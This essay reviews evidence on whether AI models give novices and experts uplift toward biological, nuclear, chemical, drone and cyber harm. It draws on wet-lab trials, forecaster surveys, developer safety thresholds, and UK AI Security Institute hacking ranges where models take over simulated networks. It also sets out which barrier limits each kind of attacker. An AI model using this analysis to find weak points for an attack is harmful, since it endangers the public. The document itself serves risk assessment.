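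Slow growth would not prevent every kind of misuse either. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward, because damage to one link can disable a whole chain. His examples are a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Someone trying to build a weapon, however, needs every link to work, as a manufacturer does, and faces the same bottlenecks.

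Defence could be especially difficult in the first years of an industrial explosion. In Binder's forecast, the boom begins with a shortage of machinery and builders, so a health ministry that wanted masks or germ-killing lamps would have to bid against the companies building robots. Factories could eventually make protective equipment for everyone.

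## Whether AI helps untrained people in the laboratory

Experiments can settle part of the disagreement about knowledge and skill. Researchers give untrained people a biological task, let some use AI models while the rest have only the internet, and compare the results. AI has helped novices a great deal on written tasks. In the largest trial in a wet lab, where people handle living material and liquids, AI made no clear difference to how many finished.

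### Scores on written tests

The best-known written test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about fixing problems in experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on parts of it. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists.

Scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Someone who guessed on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time.

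*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer computer-based tasks, usually one each. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it.

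Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of between three and four times. The reported figure of "4.16× more accurate" compares the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, with and without AI. The multiple is large partly because the novices without AI did so badly. On the virology test, they scored little better than guessing.

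Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, while the novices had ample time, so the result doesn't show that a beginner with a chatbot is as capable as a virologist.

Novices using AI did worse than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Many novices checked the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models. Novices with AI were also overconfident, averaging about 45% when they said they were completely sure.

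AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, much of AI's help on the other tasks may have come from finding the right information. The evidence is weak because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

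Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the participants were answering test questions, not planning an attack. The researchers also suggest that AI may be weakening the barrier of tacit knowledge. However, no one in the study handled laboratory equipment, and the researchers acknowledge that the study's relevance to physical work is an open question.

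Written tests can also make laboratory work look tidier than it is. When OpenAI released a new test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, it said that older tests often use charts and images selected for scientific papers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ordinary work as involving failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

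### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of novices doing physical work. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were better prepared than the general public. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. Then 77 of them, chosen at random, got AI models and the internet, while the other 76 got the internet alone.

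The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, but the staff told them only the goal of each task, so they had to find a method, choose materials from a stocklist that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the machines. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

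Three of the trial's five tasks formed a "core" sequence that represents the main stages of making a virus from its genetic code, although the virus used in the trial cannot reproduce by itself. Active Site's plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
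| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared to five without it. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people less likely to succeed, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The result also does little to rule out a real benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

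The trial was less sensitive than its organisers had intended because far fewer people finished than they expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, the result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for people like these participants.

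People with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the group without AI. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead. But partial progress matters if an attacker has more than eight weeks, since a person who has reached a late step may need only a few more attempts.

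The clearest benefit was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. That comparison excludes dropouts, who may have differed between the groups.

The result for the internet group is just as relevant to the debate about skill, because it shows that at least some of the skill of growing cells is easier to acquire than the sceptics suggest. More than half of this group, who worked without AI, taught themselves to keep human cells alive over several generations. They had good equipment and healthy cells to start with, but no teacher. Growing cells is the standard example of work that needs an experienced eye, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses it to explain personal tacit knowledge.

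The core tasks also show why multiplying average success rates is misleading. If the three tasks were independent, the rates in the table would imply that about 2% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group completed them all. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed with cells before they could try to produce the virus, but people who did well at one task also tended to do well at others. An average novice's chances therefore understate those of the most capable novices. In a large population, a few unusually able people could matter more than the average.

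### Bad advice and failed experiments

The trial's results alone do not show why most people failed. They may have done the physical work badly, or the models may have given them bad plans. In a reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent errors in the models' advice. They also traced what happened to the AI group in the DNA task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose suitable starting pieces and a method for joining them, and both choices could be worked out at a computer.

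| Stage of the DNA task | People remaining |
|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis had counted 56 people as asking for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead used the participants' notebooks to find out what each had tried in their last attempt. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

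Of the 65 people who failed the task, 48 never tried a workable plan. Seventeen of them never asked for materials, and some of those may have dropped out or spent their time on other tasks, so not all of these failures were due to the models. But 31 of the 60 people who did ask for materials used a plan that could not work, however skilled they were in the laboratory.

The 41% is the highest plausible success rate for the bench work, because people who found the right plan were probably more capable in other ways. If it applied to the whole group, perfect planning advice would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 32. The effect on the core sequence would have been smaller, because only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, a separate task for which the trial supplied the starting materials. Even if everyone had completed the DNA task, no more than 18% could have finished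 all three tasks, unless the time they saved had also helped them with the virus.

These findings weaken the argument that the trial proved the importance of tacit knowledge. In at least one task, a large part of the difficulty was getting explicit knowledge, which the models supplied poorly. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The AI group did submit its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but that would be little help to participants whose plans were wrong.

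Other evidence from the trial fits the sceptics' account better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues think watching someone do a delicate task may teach more than reading about it. During the trial, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy users of the models were no more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells.

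Four in ten people in the AI group also never sent a model a photograph, although a picture of an experiment that is going wrong might help it find the problem. It is unclear how much this hurt their results, because people who sent more pictures did no better in their work with cells.

### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot gave a slightly more favourable result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. All ten tried a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

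On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two.

Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are a poor measure of what people could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but accept that the pilot was too small to establish it. They think studies like this are more useful for observing how people and AI models work together.

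Their observations do show a practical weakness in chatbot advice. In early tests, a version that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. The early failures illustrate Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that general instructions may not fit the equipment in a particular laboratory.

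### What forecasters expected

Most specialists expected the Active Site trial to find more uplift than it did. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Each predicted what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks.

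| | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, and they overestimated how well novices would do without AI by even more than they overestimated the benefit of AI. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's observation that experts overlook much of what they know. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the types of forecaster could be due to chance.

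Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

The small change in these estimates makes sense, because an outbreak may start with an accident in a professional laboratory or with an attacker who has years of training, and the trial measured neither. But forecasters' median estimate for an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

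### People who already have training

The Active Site trial provides the least evidence about people who already have laboratory experience, the group AI may help most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who moves into biology, for instance, already knows how to run an experiment.

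Planning studies give some support to this idea. In OpenAI's early test of 100 people, AI raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the 50 experts but only 0.25 for the 50 students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the model tested is now several generations old.

Anthropic has since run its own tests with biologists and reports the results in its system cards, which describe how it tested each model before release. For Claude Mythos Preview, an advanced model from spring 2026, Anthropic asked people with doctorates to plan difficult biological work. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

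More than a dozen experts also questioned the model and rated how much it could help someone. Their median rating was two out of four, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the system card. That rating describes a "force multiplier" that saves meaningful time but does not consistently produce new insights. In a separate trial, plans for a virology procedure still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures.

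The experts found that the model was poor at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended to suggest complicated solutions over practical ones. An experienced biologist could discard many of the bad suggestions, so the same answers could be much more useful to them than to a novice.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns help with known weapons for people with only a basic technical education, and the second concerns help with new weapons for well-resourced teams. Anthropic says it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out the first kind of help. The decision does not imply that Anthropic had seen a novice succeed.

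In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the second threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its answers were unrestricted. It reached the same overall conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that this conclusion depends mostly on testers who questioned the model and found its judgement and technical advice inadequate. Such ratings depend on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities, and outsiders cannot easily reproduce the ratings.

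Developers have good reasons to keep the details of this work private, but they are also judging their own products. Their studies of experts also mostly measure plans. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of trained people doing laboratory work with and without AI. Until someone does, the claim that experts gain more than novices will rest on planning scores and reasonable guesses about how people use advice.

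One of the Active Site trial's authors explains the difficulty in a post published by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates. Success is also harder to define when a team is trying to invent something than when a novice is following an established procedure. An experiment that realistically tested dangerous research would also need careful control.

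### What the equipped laboratory left out

Both groups in the Active Site trial had the same building, machines and materials. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of AI, but the trial could not test whether participants could have obtained these things themselves.

The organisers also divided the project into separate tasks, simplified some of them, and supplied the inputs for later stages, so participants never had to complete the whole project. In a real project, each stage depends on the results of earlier ones, and an unnoticed mistake in one can ruin the next. Active Site adds that the virus it used is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. For these reasons, even the nine people who completed the core sequence have not shown that they could make a dangerous virus on their own.

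In other ways, the trial made the work harder than it would be for a determined attacker. Participants had only 156 hours, could not study between sessions and could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum. An attacker could spend a year on the project, choose whichever tools worked best, and might be far more motivated than a student paid by the hour. Novices outside the trial could therefore do better or worse than its low completion rate suggests.

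### Newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. As of early November 2026, no published wet-lab trial appears to have measured what novices can do with 2026 models. This is a serious gap because newer models make fewer of the old mistakes and, as Rodriguez and colleagues also found, handle badly written questions better.

Better answers to set questions may not give a novice good judgement about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in AI models, using 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. The models received everything the scientists had known at the time and had to choose the next step. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

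The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. With a one-sentence hint, however, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might supply that hint without noticing, but a novice would not know it was needed. The test is small, though, and each model tried each task only once. Its criteria also come from one laboratory's decisions, and another choice might sometimes have been just as good.

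Laboratory trials will probably keep lagging behind the models. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as some written tests, so a METR researcher who worked on it thinks a shortage of experienced staff is a bigger obstacle than money. He recommends running a large trial about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies use before each release. If a trial found a serious risk, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it controls, but not on one that people had already downloaded.

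Forecasters expect progress in the laboratory to be gradual. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These predictions deserve some caution, since the same forecasters' median prediction for 2025 was about five times too high. If they are right, the next trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 11%.

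## Which weapons are limited by materials and manufacturing

A lack of materials and equipment protects the public against some weapons more than others, though the Active Site trial could not test how much. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which takes a whole industry to produce. The protection is weaker against a contagious disease, because the pathogen multiplies as it spreads.

### Why nuclear material is hard to make

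Fissile material can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. Weapons use two kinds, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and a bomb needs several kilograms of either. Neither exists in nature in a usable form. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and the rest is chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by a slight difference in weight, repeating the process many times. Plutonium forms when uranium is irradiated in a nuclear reactor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, and a separate plant then has to extract it from the radioactive fuel.

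Most of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on producing fissile material. According to NTI, 63% of the spending up to the end of 1945 went on enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and 21% on producing plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, cost about $74 million, based on figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. That was 4% of the total, so the project would have cost 4% less if an AI model had done all of the laboratory's work for free.

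Later programmes did not have to copy this pattern exactly. The Oak Ridge money paid for three enrichment methods, but a country starting today can choose one it knows will work. Modern enrichment plants are also much smaller, which makes them easier to hide.

In her Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives three reasons why fissile material is such an effective barrier: the technology is expensive, it is specific to weapons, and it leaves clear signs that others can detect. The technology is not entirely specific to weapons, however, because the same materials and processes also generate electricity and make medical isotopes. A government can therefore openly build up much of what it needs for a weapon, which is why the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian plants.

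Even with better technical advice, a terrorist group could not build such plants, so it would have to steal the material or find a willing supplier.

### A bomb designed from library books

In the spring of 1964, before China had tested its first nuclear bomb, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began a secret project to find out whether a country with limited resources could design one. It became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records.

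Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could use the laboratory's computers and anything in the open literature, but no secret documents. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

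The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year. Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and submitted it to a hypothetical test the following April. They learned the result only after their last briefing, when James Frank, an experienced Livermore weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion. The device was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

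The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about the physics gave little protection even in the 1960s. An AI model might well shorten the three years. But Frank placed the participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not. Nobody built the bomb, so its success is a judgement by experts who knew what working designs looked like.

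The experiment also assumed a supply of plutonium. An appendix to the report estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost a small country about $60 million in the prices of the day, and that running them would take several hundred people and $10 million a year. The design had taken only three people, so producing the plutonium would have been the main expense for any country that wanted to use the design.

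### What the drawings leave out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that even the design of a bomb depends on skills that nobody has managed to write down. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the world would in a sense have uninvented the weapons, and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original work.

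Part of their evidence is that the first bomb designers badly underestimated the job. Early plans for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and many of them were solving engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that a good physicist needs about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer had tried and failed to put what he knew into a secret textbook.

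Their other evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its scientists still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. MacKenzie notes in *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the paper, that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium during those four years, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken.

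Pakistan's case comes closer to separating the effects of knowledge and material. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites news reports that China gave Pakistan nuclear weapon blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. This seems to have done little to speed up the programme, because Pakistani scientists still had to learn how to build what the blueprints described. If the reports are right, this is the best evidence that tacit knowledge matters even when the material is available. However, Pakistan wanted a dependable military weapon, and a terrorist group might settle for much less.

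However, every programme that MacKenzie and Spinardi examined seems to have succeeded at its first test, except Livermore, whose first two bombs failed in 1953 after its staff chose to try something new. If the missing skills were as hard to recreate as their argument implies, some of the others should have failed too. The designers they interviewed had also spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and some had an interest in saying that their experience was irreplaceable.

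MacKenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that their findings do not rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a government's programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it altogether.

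The Nth Country Experiment and MacKenzie and Spinardi's research can therefore be reconciled. Able physicists can work out a plausible design from public knowledge, but they then need a long period of practical work to build a weapon. AI could shorten both stages, but neither can produce an explosion without fissile material, which is why nuclear weapons come close to the gate model.

### If the material had been easy to find

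Nuclear bombs need a rare material, but nothing guaranteed that they would. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history of "easy nukes". In it, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone can set off such a reaction with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could persuade other physicists to stay quiet only by telling them why. Others would make the discovery independently. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder what it was hiding, and some would work it out. Bostrom then considers a ban on the materials. Governments could confiscate window panes and batteries, but there are far too many to find them all. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed and harsh surveillance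 keeps the survivors in order.

The prediction depends on some people being willing to destroy a city. Bostrom thinks a few people in any large population would be, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. Even one adult in ten million would be nearly 600 people worldwide. Critics who think motive is the main safeguard could dispute the fraction, but it would have to be extremely small to make such a world safe.

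In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no group outside a government has ever had one. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and partly to luck, since "making nukes turned out to be hard". The thought experiment can't measure how much scarce material contributed, but it does explain why secrecy would have been a poor substitute for that scarcity. Anyone who looks for a fact of physics can find it, while a few kilograms of plutonium can be guarded.

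It also implies that a material barrier lasts only until somebody finds a way to do without the material or make it cheaply. If AI speeds up research as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, that could happen sooner. But nobody has shown that an easier route to a nuclear weapon exists, and faster research could just as well make hidden facilities easier to detect.

### Chemical weapons and the problem of quantity

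A chemical weapon harms only people exposed to the chemical itself, so killing more people generally takes more of it. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, armies released about 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents in the First World War and killed more than 90,000 soldiers with them, which is more than a tonne for each death. This ratio understates how deadly chemical weapons can be, because many of the soldiers had masks and the nerve agents developed later are far more poisonous. But even with a nerve agent, the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed far fewer people than it wanted to.

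Making a chemical weapon requires other chemicals, called precursors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, lists the most important precursors and requires governments to report on them and admit inspectors. Many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so governments can't simply prohibit them, and some are far more common than plutonium. These controls do more to limit the size of an attack than to prevent attacks altogether, because a large purchase is harder to explain than a small one.

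A government with a chemical industry faces no comparable shortage. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents. The main restraints on states today are the treaty, fear of retaliation and doubts about how useful the weapons are.

So far, AI has helped most with finding toxic molecules, a part of the problem that was already solved. Sundaram recalls an early warning from 2022, when researchers showed that drug-discovery software could also propose toxic molecules. She reports that others doubted how much this mattered, because many poisons are already known and the software did not consider properties such as stability. Someone with a list of new molecules would still need the ingredients and equipment to make them. A new molecule would also still fall under the treaty, which bans toxic chemicals according to their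 purpose.

Advice on production could matter more than designs for new molecules, particularly to people with some chemical training. If Danzig is right that trained chemists can work from a recipe, a chatbot's written instructions are close to what they need, though they would still have to obtain enough of the precursors.

### Armed drones and factory output

An armed drone can usually hit only one target, so the harm drones do grows with the number available. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in October 2024 that the country's factories could make four million drones a year. In March 2025 its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, after buying more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. These are official claims and plans from a country at war, and they do not show how many drones reached the front.

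At this scale, the supply of pilots may also become a problem. An order of 4.5 million drones a year is about 12,300 a day. If each pilot flew five a day, Ukraine would need nearly 2,500 pilots on duty every day to use them all. Software that could steer a drone to its target would remove most of that need, and copying it costs almost nothing. Factory output and the supply of motors, batteries, chips and explosives would then limit the attacks more tightly than before.

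AI therefore helps owners of large drone factories more than it helps individuals. Hobby drones are cheap and legal in most countries, so someone acting alone could already carry out a small attack if he had a weapon to put on one. To kill thousands of people, he would need a stock of drones and explosives that only an army or a well-funded armed group is likely to have. The hangar full of tiny drones that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would contain about eight billion drones, roughly 1,800 times as many as Ukraine planned to buy in 2025.

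If robots built the factories, as Binder expects, this limit would weaken first for governments. It would weaken for private groups only if they could buy drones in bulk.

### Contagious agents

A disease that spreads between people needs no factory, because each infection produces the material for the next. Epidemiologists describe this spread with the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. If the number is 2 and nothing interrupts the spread, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth.

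| Reproduction number | One initial case | Ten initial cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (does not spread between people) | 1 case in total | 10 cases in total |
| 0.8 | about 5 in total | about 50 in total |
| 2 | about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round | about 1,000 new cases between the sixth and seventh rounds |

When each case infects fewer than one other person on average, the size of an outbreak stays proportional to the number of people infected at the start. When each case infects more than one, starting with ten times as many cases only brings the outbreak forward by three or four rounds of infection. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune, stay at home or get treatment, so the table describes only the early stages.

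The difference between contagious and non-contagious agents weakens part of the historical evidence about how hard biological weapons are to make. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so military programmes had to produce it in quantity, which took Stepnogorsk five years. A group that made a contagious agent could skip that work. It would still need a workspace, equipment and starting material, and makers of synthetic DNA may screen their customers.

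Bostrom gives two examples to show how this affects the number of successful attacks that society can tolerate. In the first, five moderately skilled people can build one small nuclear device in a year. Some cities might be lost, but he thinks most would probably survive. In the second, the same team can make, in the same time, a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release. He expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

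Suppose ten such teams try, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, whether they are building a nuclear device or a biological agent. The nuclear device would probably ruin one district, while the biological agent would cause a worldwide catastrophe. However, Bostrom assumes that such an agent is possible, and Montague argues that nobody could predict whether a newly designed organism would spread.

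With manufacturing no longer a barrier, protection depends more on knowledge and skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that nuclear weapons are limited by both material and expertise, while biological weapons are limited only by expertise, which she considers a high barrier. When the Soviet Union opened a virology institute called Vector in the 1970s, it hired leading virologists and sent experienced weapons scientists to train them, but the virologists still spent about five years learning the work. Former American weapons scientists told her that they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

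Those years don't transfer directly to a small group, and skills become easier with time. Dennis describes how the standard method for copying DNA worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that anyone with a little training can use. Nobody knows how many of the remaining skills will also be built into machines.

According to Sundaram, the US National Academies found in March 2025 that AI tools could already help design simple biological molecules, including toxins, or soon would, but could not create a new virus. A toxin does not reproduce, so anyone who designed one would still have to manufacture it. In early 2025, then, AI was most useful for designing the biological weapons that materials still limit. The tools have improved since, and the finding may not hold for long.

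### Comparing the weapons

The table shows the main constraint on each kind of actor that wants to cause mass harm. Entries marked E rest mainly on evidence, such as historical programmes, spending records or trials, and those marked J rest mainly on judgement. Some of the evidence is thin, particularly for non-state groups, where it often comes from Aum Shinrikyo alone.

| Weapon | Novice | Expert group | State | What AI changes |
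|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material (E) | Fissile material (E) | Cost, time and risk of detection while producing the material (E) | Speeds up design and engineering, but supplies no material (J) |
| Chemical | Skill and precursors (J) | Making and spreading enough of the agent (E) | The treaty and fear of retaliation, since industry can supply the material (J) | Proposes new molecules (E); may help trained people with production (J) |
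| Armed drones | Explosives, and money for more than a few drones (J) | Number of drones and explosives (J) | Factory output and trained pilots (J) | Replaces pilots, which leaves output as the main limit (J) |
| Biological agents that do not spread | Skill (E) | Skill in producing and spreading enough of the agent (E) | Adapting production to a particular plant (E) | Helps with design and planning (E); effect on production unknown (J) |
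| Contagious agents | Reliable guidance and laboratory skill (E) | Specialised expertise and a place to work unnoticed (J) | Inability to control the spread, and fear of retaliation (J) | Improves plans (E); could weaken the main remaining barrier if it also improves laboratory work (J) |

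## How much harm can be done through computers alone

Nobody can make any of the weapons in the table with a computer alone. Cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation need far fewer physical inputs, so they are the best test of the claim that AI could do serious harm before it brings material abundance.

### How quickly AI has learned to hack

The most detailed public measurements of AI models' hacking ability come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation. AISI gives models hacking tasks, measures or estimates how long a human expert would need for each, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

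In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. The length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

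The newest models are too good for this test to measure them well. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. The human times are uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

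These tasks mostly test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines many. So AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By May a newer version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten.

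The chain model helps to explain this quick improvement. If the steps were independent, an AI would need a 96.3% success rate at each step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability at each step therefore doubles the number of complete attacks. Long chains also give less protection on a computer than in a laboratory, because an AI can often detect a failed step immediately and try again within seconds.

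The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI spent the next five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate weak point. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

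| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
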